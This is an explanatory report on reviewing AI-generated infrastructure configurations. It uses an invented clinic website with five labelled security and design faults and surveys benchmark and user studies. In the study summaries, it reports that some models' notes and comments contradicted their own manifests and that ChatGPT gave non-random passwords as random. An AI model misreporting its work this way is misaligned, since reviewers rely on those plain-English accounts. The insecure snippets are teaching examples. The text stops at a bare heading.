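# How non-experts can review AI-generated infrastructure configurations for security flaws and design errors

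## Generated deployment configurations and the people who review them

A deployment configuration is a set of text files that specify a computer system's servers, networks, storage, permissions and containers, and the settings for each. Engineers call the practice of keeping these specifications in files infrastructure as code. The alternative is to click through a cloud company's web pages or type commands at a running system, which leaves little for anyone to inspect. According to the documentation of Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running containers, direct commands provide no audit trail and do not fit into a process for reviewing changes. With a file, a second person can at least review the configuration before it takes effect.

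Language models now write deployment configurations on request, often for people who could not have written them. Those people still have to approve the configuration, which means deciding whether it is safe and whether it is what they need.

### From text to running system

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is one of the most common tools for infrastructure as code. A Terraform file lists resources, such as databases, storage buckets and firewall rules. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that the language is declarative, meaning that the user describes the desired end state and leaves the steps to the tool. Users don't have to write "create the network, then put the database in it", because Terraform works out the order from the dependencies between resources. Plug-ins called providers translate each resource into requests to a cloud company such as Amazon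 Web Services (AWS). Terraform also records what it has already built in a state file, and compares the configuration with that file to determine what has to change.

The `terraform apply` command applies a configuration to real infrastructure. It first produces a plan showing what it would create, change or destroy, then waits for someone to approve the whole plan by typing "yes". Terraform then carries out the plan, running independent operations in parallel, and updates the state file, according to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*. The `-auto-approve` option, documented in HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, skips the approval prompt. Terraform also skips the prompt when someone passes it a previously saved plan, because it treats passing the plan as approval.

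Kubernetes works from the same idea but never stops working. It runs containers (programs packaged together with what they need in order to run) on a group of machines called a cluster, and its configuration files are called manifests. Here is part of one:

```yaml
spec:
  replicas: 2
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: web
        image: nginx:1.14.2
        securityContext:
          privileged: true
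```

The second line means that two copies of the web program should be running at all times. If one crashes, Kubernetes starts another. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares the mechanism to a thermostat, in which someone sets a temperature and the device switches the heating on or off until the room matches. The documentation calls what the user creates from a manifest a "record of intent", but it records what somebody typed, which may not be what they intended. The last line of the excerpt, for example, removes most of the barriers between the container and the machine underneath. According to Kubernetes' *Security*, privileged Pods (a Pod is one or more containers that run together) "disable most security mechanisms". If an administrator notices the problem and shuts down one of the two copies by hand, Kubernetes will start a replacement from the same manifest, including that line.

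Kubernetes and Terraform both check a configuration before acting on it, but they mostly check its form. Kubernetes can reject a manifest that contains a field it does not recognise, such as the misspelt `privilegd`, but it accepts the correctly spelt `privileged` unless the cluster's administrators have set up a policy against it. Terraform also rejects malformed files, but Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) found in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* that a model's skill at writing valid Terraform is a poor guide to whether the Terraform is secure.

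After that, the line is live. When someone changes a firewall rule, AWS applies the change automatically to every resource associated with that set of rules, according to AWS's *Security group rules*. There is no interval in which the mistake exists only on paper. (An exception: some changes to an existing database wait for its next maintenance window unless the configuration orders them at once, as the documentation of a rival tool, Pulumi's *aws.rds.Instance* (2025), notes. That is no help with a new database, which has its settings from the moment Terraform creates it.)

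### Who counts as a non-expert reviewer

A non-expert reviewer is someone who must approve a configuration that they did not build and do not have the training to write. These two handicaps are separate, and people often have only one.

Suppose a clinic hires an experienced cloud engineer for an afternoon to review its configuration files. She can easily read every line, but because she did not build the system, she can't tell from the files whether a storage bucket named `docs` holds parking maps or biopsy results.

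The clinic's practice manager has the opposite problem with the clinic's old website. He built it himself from a tutorial, and he knows what every piece is for and which ones he has never dared to change. But he doesn't know what permissions the servers have, because he set them by ticking a box as the tutorial instructed.

Now the same manager asks a model to replace the old site and gets back several hundred lines of Terraform. He is a non-expert reviewer in the full sense, because he didn't build any of it and cannot read it, but he has to type "yes" to approve the deployment.

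Experts are more likely to be unfamiliar with a system when its configuration is generated. If a colleague at a clinic writes the configuration, at least one person there can remember why a storage bucket exists, but if a model writes it from a short request, nobody there made most of the choices in the file. The clinic's manager still knows things that the engineer does not, such as that patients' letters are confidential and that losing a day of bookings would mean forty people turning up to find no appointment. The intent behind a system is what its owner needs it to do and to prevent, and it counts even if nobody wrote it down.

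### The clinic's booking site

In this invented example, a clinic manager asks a model, "Build us a website on AWS where patients can book appointments and download their letters. It should keep working if one of the servers fails." The settings described below are real.

The model produced a common design. Web servers run the site, and AWS can replace any of them at any time. A database holds patients' accounts and the doctors' timetables. A storage bucket, a named container for files in AWS's storage service S3, holds the letters. The servers have a role, which is a set of permissions, that lets them use the bucket. The excerpts include only what is relevant to the five faults, and the labels A to E are not in the model's files.

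Fault A is in the database and its firewall:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "clinic" {
  engine                 = "postgres"
  publicly_accessible    = true
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.database.id]
}

resource "aws_security_group" "database" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}
```

This configuration gives the database a public address and accepts connections to it from anywhere on the internet. A security group is AWS's name for a set of firewall rules, 5432 is the port on which this kind of database listens, and `0.0.0.0/0` is shorthand for every IPv4 address. AWS's *Configure security group rules* warns about this value and advises customers to admit only the specific addresses that need access. A stranger would still need a password to reach the records, but can now connect to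 the database and try to guess it. AWS's *Setting up public or private access in Amazon RDS* (RDS is the company's database service) recommends private access for sensitive data and gives healthcare applications as an example. Public access defaults to false in an older copy of the Terraform documentation for this resource, OpenFabr's *Resource*, so the configuration had to turn it on explicitly.

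Fault B is in the role:

```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "web" {
  role = aws_iam_role.web.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:*"
      Resource = "*"
    }]
  })
}
```

The asterisks mean "anything", so the web servers can read, overwrite or delete every file in every bucket in the clinic's AWS account, including buckets unrelated to bookings, such as the payroll archive. The site only needs to store and fetch letters. Anyone who breaks into one web server gets the same access to every bucket.

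Fault C concerns the letters themselves:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "docs" {
  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.docs.id
  block_public_policy     = false
  restrict_public_buckets = false
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "docs" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.docs.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect    = "Allow"
      Principal = "*"
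      Action    = ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"]
      Resource  = [aws_s3_bucket.docs.arn, "${aws_s3_bucket.docs.arn}/*"]
    }]
  })
}
```

Anyone can list the bucket's contents and download any letter in it, with no account or password. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to every new bucket by default, as it announced in *Heads-Up*, so the configuration needs one resource to switch off the block and another to grant access. A model might well write both simply because patients need to open their letters from a link, and public access makes every link work.

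For fault D the reader has to go back to the database, where the same resource contains three more lines:

```hcl
  backup_retention_period = 0
  deletion_protection     = false
  skip_final_snapshot     = true
```

AWS keeps backups of this database for zero days, which means automated backups are off, according to AWS's *Backup retention period*. Nothing prevents someone from deleting the database, and AWS won't make a final copy first. Terraform can also delete it without anyone asking for that, because AWS can't make certain changes to an existing database. When an edit requires one of those changes, Terraform deletes the database and creates an empty replacement.

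Removing the first two lines would not help, because Terraform's defaults are 0 and false, according to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation. AWS's default is one day of backups for a database created through its programming interface and seven days for one created through its web pages. So a Terraform file that doesn't mention backups can leave a clinic worse off than if the manager had clicked through AWS's web forms. Even turning on automated backups would not protect against every accident, because by default AWS removes them as soon as someone deletes the database, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*.

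Fault E takes two resources that look unrelated:

```hcl
resource "aws_launch_template" "web" {
  user_data = base64encode(<<-EOT
    #!/bin/bash
    echo "BOOKINGS_FILE=/var/lib/clinic/bookings.db" >> /etc/clinic.env
    systemctl restart clinic-site
  EOT
  )
}

resource "aws_autoscaling_group" "web" {
  min_size = 1
  max_size = 3
}
```

The upper block is the recipe for a new web server, and it puts the file of appointments in a folder on that server's own disk. The lower block tells AWS to keep between one and three such servers running and to replace any that fails. Each of these is a reasonable thing to do on its own. Together they mean that when a server fails, a fresh one takes over within minutes, as the manager asked, with no appointments in it. The old disk has gone with the old server. (A busy morning would cause a different mess, since a second server would start with its own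 empty file.)

### What the owner sees

The manager types "yes", waits 15 minutes and opens the site. He creates a patient account, books an appointment for Tuesday at ten, and finds the booking still there when he logs back in. He downloads a test letter on his phone. He asks the receptionist to try the site, and she has no complaints. The site works by any ordinary standard, and the trial was sensible.

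| Fault | What the trial shows | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A: database open to the internet | Accounts load normally | A stranger finds the database and gets past the password |
| B: servers may do anything to every bucket | Letters arrive in the bucket | An intruder takes over one web server |
| C: letters readable by everyone | The test letter opens | Someone without an account lists the bucket |
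| D: no backups, no deletion protection | Nothing, as no page of the site depends on backups | Somebody deletes the database, or a bad update damages it |
| E: bookings on a server's own disk | The booking is still there after logging in again | AWS replaces the server |

Trying the site out can make some of these faults more likely. If the model had given the servers too little permission, the letters page would have shown an error and the manager would have asked for a correction. This is a failure to run, which means that the tool rejects the configuration or that the resulting system does not start or respond, and noticing one takes no training. Too much permission produces no error. A manager who reports every error and asks the model to remove it may therefore push the configuration towards looser settings while each round of testing looks like progress.

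### Two questions

The reviewer has to answer two questions about a configuration that runs: is it secure, and is it the right system?

Faults A, B and C are security flaws, which are settings or missing settings that give someone access or power they should not have. Faults D and E are design errors, which are choices that run and may be secure but do not serve the system's purpose. A configuration can have one kind of fault without the other. If somebody closed the database to the internet, narrowed the role's permissions and made the bucket private, the clinic's site would be secure but would still lose all its bookings the next time AWS replaced a server.

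Both answers depend on intent, though this is easy to overlook for security. A bucket that everyone can read is the correct choice for a clinic's leaflets and opening hours. AWS lists legitimate uses for a publicly accessible database, including development from a programmer's own machine, though with strict limits on who may connect. A file on a server's own disk is harmless if the site can regenerate its contents. In his two sentences, the manager didn't specify who may read the letters or how much data the clinic could stand to lose. He could easily have answered both questions, but he can't tell from the Terraform how the model settled them.

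## Kinds of fault in generated configurations and how common they are

A generated configuration can fail to run, or it can run and still contain security flaws or design errors. Researchers have counted failures to run and security flaws in thousands of generated files. They have hardly counted design errors, because a program can't detect them without a description of what the owner wanted.

### Hard cases

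Suppose the clinic has a second bucket, `images`, for the photographs on its home page, and the model makes it public in the same way as `docs` in fault C. The photographs should be public, since a patient's browser has to fetch them without a password. The two blocks of Terraform would differ only in the bucket's name, so nobody could find the flaw in `docs` from the settings alone.

A missing setting is harder to see than a wrong one. Fault D includes the line `backup_retention_period = 0`, and a manager who knows nothing about databases can notice the word "backup" next to a zero and ask about it. If the model had left the line out, the database would still have no backups, but the manager would have to know already that the setting exists to ask about it. He also can't assume that missing lines are always safe or always unsafe, because Terraform's default is safe for public access and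 unsafe for backups.

Some flaws are invisible even to someone reading the line that contains them. In 2024 the security consultancy Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet for Terraform that would set up a Windows server, a test described in *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*. Both supplied working code with an administrator's password written into it. When the company asked for random passwords instead, ChatGPT produced a list that looked random, but it had not used a random number generator. The company warned that others who made the same request would probably get the same list. A reviewer can see that a file contains a password, which is already a problem, but can't tell from the characters whether the password was randomly generated.

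Some failures to run are also hard to classify. Vargas and colleagues tested whether Terraform could produce a plan from generated files that had already passed its validity check. In 346 of the 413 failures, the model had declared a variable without giving it a value, and Terraform stopped because no one was there to supply one. This counts as a failure to run, but it might be the best outcome for the clinic, because a file that won't run until someone specifies which addresses may reach the database is safer than one in which the model has filled in `0.0.0.0/0`.

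One incident can involve faults of different kinds. If a stranger guesses the database password (fault A) and deletes everything, the clinic has nothing to restore from (fault D). Closing the database to the internet would prevent the break-in, and keeping backups somewhere the stranger couldn't reach would limit the damage.

### What it takes to see each fault

Faults A and B are visible in the file alone, at least to someone who can read it. A reader who knows what port 5432 and `0.0.0.0/0` mean can object to fault A without asking what the clinic does, because hardly any system needs a database that the whole internet can reach. Likewise, hardly any website needs permission to delete every file in every bucket that its owner has. (Writing the correct, narrower permission does take some knowledge of the site.)

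Identifying faults C and D requires both reading the file and knowing what the owner intended. The file shows that the bucket is public and that backups are off, but only the owner can say whether either is wrong. If the database held only a timetable that the receptionist could reload from a spreadsheet, leaving backups off would be a reasonable way to save money.

Fault E is easiest to find in the running system. An experienced engineer might work it out from the file by connecting the two resources and guessing what `bookings.db` holds. The manager could find it without that knowledge by looking for Tuesday's appointment after someone deliberately shut down a server.

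Most studies count faults with scanners, which are programs that compare a configuration with a library of rules, without running it, and report each broken rule as a finding. A scanner has no access to the owner's intent, so it reports a public bucket in the same way whether it holds the photographs or the letters. A count of findings therefore includes settings that are fine for their owner and leaves out most faults like E.

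### Sixteen models and one web server

Failures to run are the easiest faults to count. Rory McCune, a specialist in container security, built a tool called Dearbhadh that gives the same Kubernetes tasks to different models. For Dearbhadh's *Manifest Test Assessment* (2026), he tested 16 models from March to May that year. He used three prompts, all asking for a manifest that would run nginx, a common web server, and make it reachable over the network. The basic prompt asked for nothing else. The production prompt added that the configuration should be suitable for production use, and the hardened prompt added that it should be properly secured and hardened.

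The tests then applied each manifest to a small cluster on a local machine and compared the manifest's settings with Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards. The strictest level, Restricted, requires among other things that containers do not run as root, the Linux account with full administrator privileges.

| Prompt | Manifests that deployed, of 16 | Deployed and rated Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 | 0 |
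| Production | 8 | 5 |
| Hardened | 13 | 11 |

None of the 14 manifests that deployed under the basic prompt had a security context, the block that limits what a container may do. They also did not turn on the dangerous privileged mode, so a reviewer had no suspicious line to ask about. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to add protections without being asked, and its manifest did not start.

The drop to eight under the production prompt has a common cause. In all eight failures, the model had tried to add security settings but had got them wrong or had not made the other changes that they required. The most frequent mistake looked like this:

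```yaml
securityContext:
  runAsUser: 0
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
    add: ["NET_BIND_SERVICE"]
```

Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities. This excerpt runs the container as root (user 0) but removes every capability except the one that lets a program use low-numbered ports such as port 80. This looks sensible because a web server needs a port, but the standard nginx image needs another capability when it starts as root. The main nginx process hands requests to worker processes that run under a less powerful account, user 101. At startup, it makes user 101 the owner of some folders for temporary files so that the workers can write to them. Changing a folder's owner requires the CHOWN capability, which the excerpt has removed, so Linux refuses the change and nginx exits. Kubernetes restarts the container after the crash, and nginx fails again at the same step.

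Across the three prompts, 13 manifests did not deploy, six of them because of this ownership failure. The other seven failed for various reasons. GPT 5.4 set everything up for port 8080 but left out the file that would make nginx listen there. Kimi K2.6 answered the basic prompt with a web page instead of a manifest. A Qwen model running locally invented field names that Kubernetes does not recognise, such as "container security context".

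A manifest can avoid the ownership failure by running nginx as user 101 from the start, on a port that needs no special permission and with folders that user 101 can write to. Under the hardened prompt, Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler solution, a version of nginx built to run without root. But if a manager only reports the crash, the model may delete the line that drops the capabilities, which gets the site running with looser settings.

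The models' explanations of their files were unreliable. Qwen 3.6 Plus's notes recommended running nginx without root on port 8080, but its production manifest ran nginx as root on port 80. A comment in Claude Sonnet 4.6's manifest said that nginx needed root to use its port, but the same manifest had moved nginx to port 8080, which doesn't require root. A non-expert reviewer would naturally read the notes and comments first, because only those are in plain English.

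These results cover one small task with no database or confidential data, so they provide no evidence on faults like D and E. According to Dearbhadh's *Methodology*, each model made one attempt, and the tests reduced every deployment to one copy. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, scored the models, including Anthropic's own, and wrote the reports under McCune's direction. The security ratings are not entirely consistent. GPT 5.5 and the local Qwen model both left out every security setting under the basic prompt, yet one manifest is rated Baseline and the other None. The deployment counts are more reliable because they depend on whether a container became ready.

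### Generated files compared with human ones

Scanners find problems in almost any configuration, including those written by experienced engineers, so a count of problems in generated files means little without a count from human-written files for comparison. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) provides both. It introduces GenIaC-SecBench, a benchmark of 100 deployment tasks. Sixty are simple, such as creating a bucket with certain properties, and 40 are complex, such as building a system with a network, databases and monitoring. Shaw gave the tasks to nine models, two of which also ran in other reasoning modes, for a total of 12 model configurations. They produced 1,196 usable files, and the remaining four were too long to finish. Shaw then ran three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) on these files and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

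The main measure is the number of findings per resource:

findings per resource = all findings from the three scanners ÷ resources declared in the file

If all three scanners flag the same public bucket, that counts as three findings. This applies equally to human-written and generated files, so it affects a comparison between them less than it affects an absolute count.

Small files have more findings per resource than large ones, whoever writes them, so dividing by the number of resources is not enough for a fair comparison. The human templates averaged 4.51 findings per resource when they declared a single resource and 1.10 when they declared twenty or more. The generated files declared about three resources on average for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones, while the human templates averaged about five. On the complex tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of 0.49 findings per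 resource, against 1.00 for the human templates, so it would look safer than a person if file size were ignored.

Shaw therefore compared files of similar size. In this comparison, every model configuration had 3.21 to 3.87 times the human rate of findings per resource.

| Resources in the file | Generated rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
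| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Only the files with one resource are above the overall range, so the overall figure depends heavily on them. The clinic's complete configuration would probably declare twenty resources or more, and the data do not show that models do worse than people on files of that size. This should not reassure the manager much, because at 1.10 findings per resource, a human-written file with twenty resources would still have about 22.

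The top row matters more once the site is running, when the manager might ask the model to add a bucket for X-rays and get back a few lines that look obviously correct. Shaw argues that people review short pieces of configuration least carefully, although these have the largest gap. This is plausible, but Shaw measured only the files, not how carefully people review them.

Raw counts of findings can be a misleading basis for choosing a model, because models that write more infrastructure give the scanners more to check. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote long files, had 573 findings that Trivy or KICS rated high or critical. Phi3, a small model from Microsoft, had just one finding that they rated by severity, and it was medium, but phi3 wrote almost no infrastructure that the tools could read. Shaw estimates that phi3 had 4.64 times as many findings per resource as Claude Opus 4.6.

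The prompts weaken the comparison with people. Shaw classified 52 of the 100 tasks as asking for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins, so a model that provided it was following instructions. Another 33 tasks asked for a protective setting, and only 15 described what the system should do without mentioning security. The first version of the preprint wrongly described all the prompts as neutral in this way. Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher not involved in the project, found the error by examining the published data, and Shaw corrected it.

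With the 52 insecure requests removed, every configuration is still above the human baseline, at 2.40 to 3.87 times its rate. Chauhan classified the prompts somewhat differently, which gives a range of 2.48 to 4.21. So the gap is not due only to models obeying insecure requests. These data don't establish how models behave when nobody mentions security, which is the clinic's situation. The neutral prompts give 4.01 times the human rate under one classification and 2.50 under the other, and Shaw considers that group too small and too sensitive to the sorting to support a conclusion.

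The people who wrote the 634 templates were also not working on the same 100 tasks as the models, and many of the templates are published examples rather than configurations from working businesses. Shaw does not claim to know whether this makes the human rate too high or too low. The scanners examined every generated file, although only 27 to 35 per cent of those from the leading models passed a format check, so some of the findings are in configurations that nobody could have deployed as written.

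GenIaC-SecBench is a preprint by a single author. A finding means that a configuration broke a scanner's rule, which doesn't mean a breach occurred. Trivy and KICS rated about half of their findings as low severity or informational. Most of the findings overall did not fit any of Shaw's categories. Among those that did, network settings were the largest group and permissions the second largest. Faults A and B belong to these two groups.

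### When the request mentions security

Vargas and colleagues tested whether models include more protections when prompts ask for them, using 17 AWS tasks and three levels of prompt. The plainest did not mention security. The next added general guidelines, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The most detailed listed the scanners' rules by identifier, along with the settings needed to satisfy them. Each of the seven models wrote 510 files, and the researchers scanned only those that passed Terraform's validity check.

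The table shows the share of files in which Trivy found nothing of medium severity or worse. The paper calls the Claude model "Claude Opus 4", but the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| General guidelines | 76% | 74% | 36% |
| Scanner rules listed | 93% | 79% | 16% |

A few general sentences that a clinic manager could write made a very large difference. The detailed prompt improved Claude's and Gemini's results further but made GPT-5.4's results worse. It led GPT-5.4 to add encrypted logs and other more elaborate structures, and Trivy could not resolve the connections between them. In some of GPT-5.4's files, an encryption key and a log depended on each other, so Terraform had no valid order in which to create them. As in McCune's tests, an attempt to improve security produced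 configurations that could not run.

Four smaller open models gained almost nothing from any of this. WizardCoder 33B, for instance, wrote valid Terraform 78 per cent of the time, but when it was given the scanner rules, only one of its 121 valid files passed Trivy.

Pass rates were much lower with Checkov. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the three large models produced a single file that passed. Even when the prompt listed the rules, only 23 per cent of Claude's files passed, 2 per cent of Gemini's and 1 per cent of GPT-5.4's. A file passed only if it broke none of Checkov's rules. The rule that files broke most often requires a notification when something changes in a bucket, and the next requires a copy of the bucket's contents in another region. A small clinic could reasonably do without the notifications. The pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish files with a fault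 as dangerous as fault C from files that only lack a feature their owner doesn't need.

The test covered storage, encryption keys and private networks but not databases or roles, so it provides little evidence about faults A, B and D.

Vargas and colleagues found large differences between models, while Shaw found almost none and concluded that switching to another leading model would not help much. These results are compatible, because all the models in the Terraform test scored close to zero when the prompt did not mention security, and differed only when the researchers asked for protections. Models may behave similarly by default but differ in how well they carry out security instructions, in which case the choice of model matters mainly to people who give such instructions. Shaw also found that switching on Claude Opus 4.6's extended thinking reduced findings per resource by 13 per cent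 on the simple tasks, but telling the model in the prompt to think step by step had no measurable effect.

A larger study from Mitsubishi Electric supports the view that scanner findings are normal in generated files. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, gave 458 AWS tasks to 11 models available in 2025, most of them small or inexpensive. If OpenTofu, the open-source equivalent of Terraform, rejected a file, the model received the error message and could try again, with up to five attempts in total. The researchers then ran Checkov on the results, and a typical file broke about five to fifteen rules.

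Newer models did not break fewer of Checkov's rules. GPT-5 mini's files had 3,925 failures in total, compared with 3,056 for GPT-4o mini and 2,227 for CodeLlama 7B, a small model from the 2024 generation. As with phi3, though to a lesser degree, these totals are not directly comparable, because models that declared more resources gave Checkov more to check and Hase and colleagues did not match files by size. About 70 per cent of the failures were informational or of low severity, and none was critical. The study used only Checkov's standard rules and left out files that Checkov could not read.

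The same researchers had GPT-5.1 grade how well each file matched the request, on a scale from one to five. Most files from the recent OpenAI models received a five. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.1 may be biased towards files from other OpenAI models. A more basic problem is that the score only measures how well a file matches the written request. The clinic's configuration might well receive a five, since patients can book appointments and download their letters, and the manager never specified that strangers should not be able to download them.

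### Fewer failures to run, and what remains

The 458 tasks come from IaC-Eval, a benchmark that Kon and colleagues published in 2024. According to *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), each task pairs a plain-language description with a specification of the infrastructure it should produce, and a generated file must be valid and match the specification to pass. GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt in 19.36 per cent of cases. That figure is out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that models cannot write Terraform.

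*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) repaired and modernised 186 of the tasks and tested later models. GPT-5.4 succeeded on its first attempt, without help, 62.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4o succeeded 41.4 per cent of the time without help, and 84.4 per cent when it could look up documentation and make up to three corrections after errors.

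The kinds of failure also changed. Jouini recorded whether each file failed Terraform's validity check, failed to produce a plan, or passed both checks but did not match the specification. Without help, GPT-4o failed 109 tasks, and 18 of those files had passed both checks. GPT-5.4 failed only 70, but 28 of those files had passed both. The share of failures with no error message from Terraform therefore rose from 17 to 40 per cent. A better model produces fewer faults in total, but a reviewer who relies on error messages will miss a larger proportion of them.

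Letting GPT-4o correct its errors had a similar effect. The number of files that failed the validity check fell from 27 to 8, and the number that could not produce a plan fell from 19 to 7, but mismatches with the specification rose from 9 to 14. Mismatches rose because more files passed the earlier checks, which exposed mismatches, and not because the corrections spoiled good files.

When Jouini then added the text of each specification to the prompt, the 14 mismatches fell to three. Most of the 14 had apparently occurred because the description left out something the specification required, not because the model was unable to write it. These mismatches are the closest any of the studies comes to a count of design errors. Jouini could count them because each task came with a precise record of what the infrastructure had to contain. The clinic manager's two-sentence request has no such record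 and doesn't mention backups.

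## What reviewers without expertise notice and miss

Both the model and the person who approves its configuration affect whether a fault reaches the running system. A good reviewer needs four abilities, and most studies have measured only one or two of them.

### Four abilities

Fault A is the database that accepts connections from anywhere on the internet. If the clinic manager reads through the Terraform and stops at `0.0.0.0/0` because something about it bothers him, he has noticed the fault unaided. If he misses it, but sees why it is bad when a friend tells him that the line lets anybody connect to the patients' database, he has recognised a fault that someone else pointed out. He also has to judge how much each fault matters, because he might delay the launch for one and live with another for a month. And he has to know how sure to be. If he reads 300 lines, understands about 20 of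 them and sees nothing wrong, he needs to realise that he has learned very little about the file.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. The manager might never notice a public bucket in Terraform, but once he knows about it, he can judge its importance better than a hired engineer can, because he knows the bucket holds patients' letters. Experiments that give reviewers checklists or explained scanner findings direct them to particular faults, so they mostly measure recognition and are weak evidence about what reviewers notice on their own.

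### Business users who knew there were mistakes

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) studied people in much the same position as the manager. They recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development who used data at work but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures for an invented TV company. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had written and run the code for each analysis and explained its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanations, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary.

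The researchers did a lot to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before they listed its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

Even so, participants did not reliably find any of the flaws. Only one person spotted many of them, and all ten missed some that Virk and Liu considered safety-critical, meaning that they could lead a business into a bad decision.

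A lack of technical training doesn't fully explain this. In one task, the model had to estimate how far sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Noticing that flaw takes no knowledge of statistics, yet only five of the ten participants objected. In another task, the model looked for the advertising spending that would maximise sales, but considered only amounts within the range the company had spent before. Anyone in marketing would think of spending more than that, yet nobody objected that the model hadn't considered it. Most participants also accepted an explanation of sudden peaks in sales even though it ignored holidays.

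Participants were better at catching errors stated in an explanation than omissions from it. When the model was asked to add variables that might help predict sales, no participant named one that it should have added but hadn't. Virk and Liu describe this as a pattern in the answers but don't give separate detection rates for stated and omitted flaws, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The participants could find some flaws in technical material, which was involved in almost three quarters of the flaws they found. But some of their objections were wrong. A real estate manager complained that the model should use more of the data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice. A clinic manager trying hard to find problems could make the same kind of mistake and have the model change a correct setting.

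Virk and Liu then tried to find out why people had missed so much. Perhaps the model's decisions were hard to spot in ordinary paragraphs, or perhaps people accepted each decision because they couldn't think of an alternative. In a second survey, 18 new participants read explanations that set out each step separately. For half of the tasks, the explanations also listed two alternatives to each decision. This is how many people noticed that the model had tried only one price:

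| Layout of the explanation | Noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps seem to have made an obvious flaw easier to see, and adding alternatives seems to have made it harder to see again. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different kind of regression, and one marketing manager complained that they focused on methodology. But the groups were so small that a gap of this size would arise by chance more than one time in ten even if the layout made no difference. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout wasn't the only change from the first. This was also the only flaw that separate steps made much easier to find.

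On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, and Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may make people think harder in general. They call this early evidence.

The alternatives provided a rough test of recognition, because some of them pointed directly to a shortcoming in the model's approach. Some participants saw that the alternative was better and others didn't, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. The rest of the surveys measured whether participants noticed problems, which was easier because everyone knew there was something to find. Virk and Liu didn't measure participants' confidence or how well they judged a flaw's severity.

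### From sales analyses to Terraform

Omissions are probably hard to notice in infrastructure too, and may be even harder. A marketer can imagine what else might affect sales, but the manager has no reason to wonder about `deletion_protection` if he has never heard of it. People probably also fail to apply ordinary knowledge, just as the marketers knew about holidays but didn't think of them while reading about statistics. The manager knows that the letters are confidential, but he would have to connect that knowledge to the line `Principal = "*"`.

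The detection rates don't apply directly to the manager's review. Virk and Liu's participants read English that the researchers had checked, whereas the manager has the Terraform and perhaps the model's notes. McCune found notes that contradicted the manifests they accompanied. Nobody warns the manager about mistakes or pays him to find them, and he has already seen the site work. But he may try harder than someone filling in a survey for $8, because these are his patients. Some infrastructure faults are also more clear-cut than a debatable choice of statistical method. Overall, his task looks harder than the participants' task, but no one has measured the difference.

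A controlled study could test directly what non-experts notice and miss by giving them Terraform files with known faults and counting the faults they find. We found no such study, though one may exist. Most of the available evidence comes from professional developers, who have the advantage of being able to read code.

### Engineers without a warning

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The engineers could choose to add a feature to a website, set up a new project, or fix a program that mixed up different users' files. None of the instructions mentioned security, so the study measured what the engineers noticed without a warning, although the interview may have made them think about security.

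Two of the 14 engineers caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One had asked for code that lets users edit their profiles. She noticed on her own that Gemini's version took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending a different ID. The second engineer learned of a type of attack he hadn't considered only after asking Gemini whether any security concerns remained. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or said they were happy with code that still had vulnerabilities.

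The engineer who found the profile flaw had only about a year and a half of professional experience, and more senior participants missed critical problems. Several had described the relevant types of vulnerability in the interview and then didn't look for them. Low stakes may explain some of this, since one engineer said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his actual job. Bappy and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory because the sample was small. But if these engineers often failed to look for flaws they could have explained, the manager has to think to look for flaws as well as understand what he sees.

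### Confidence

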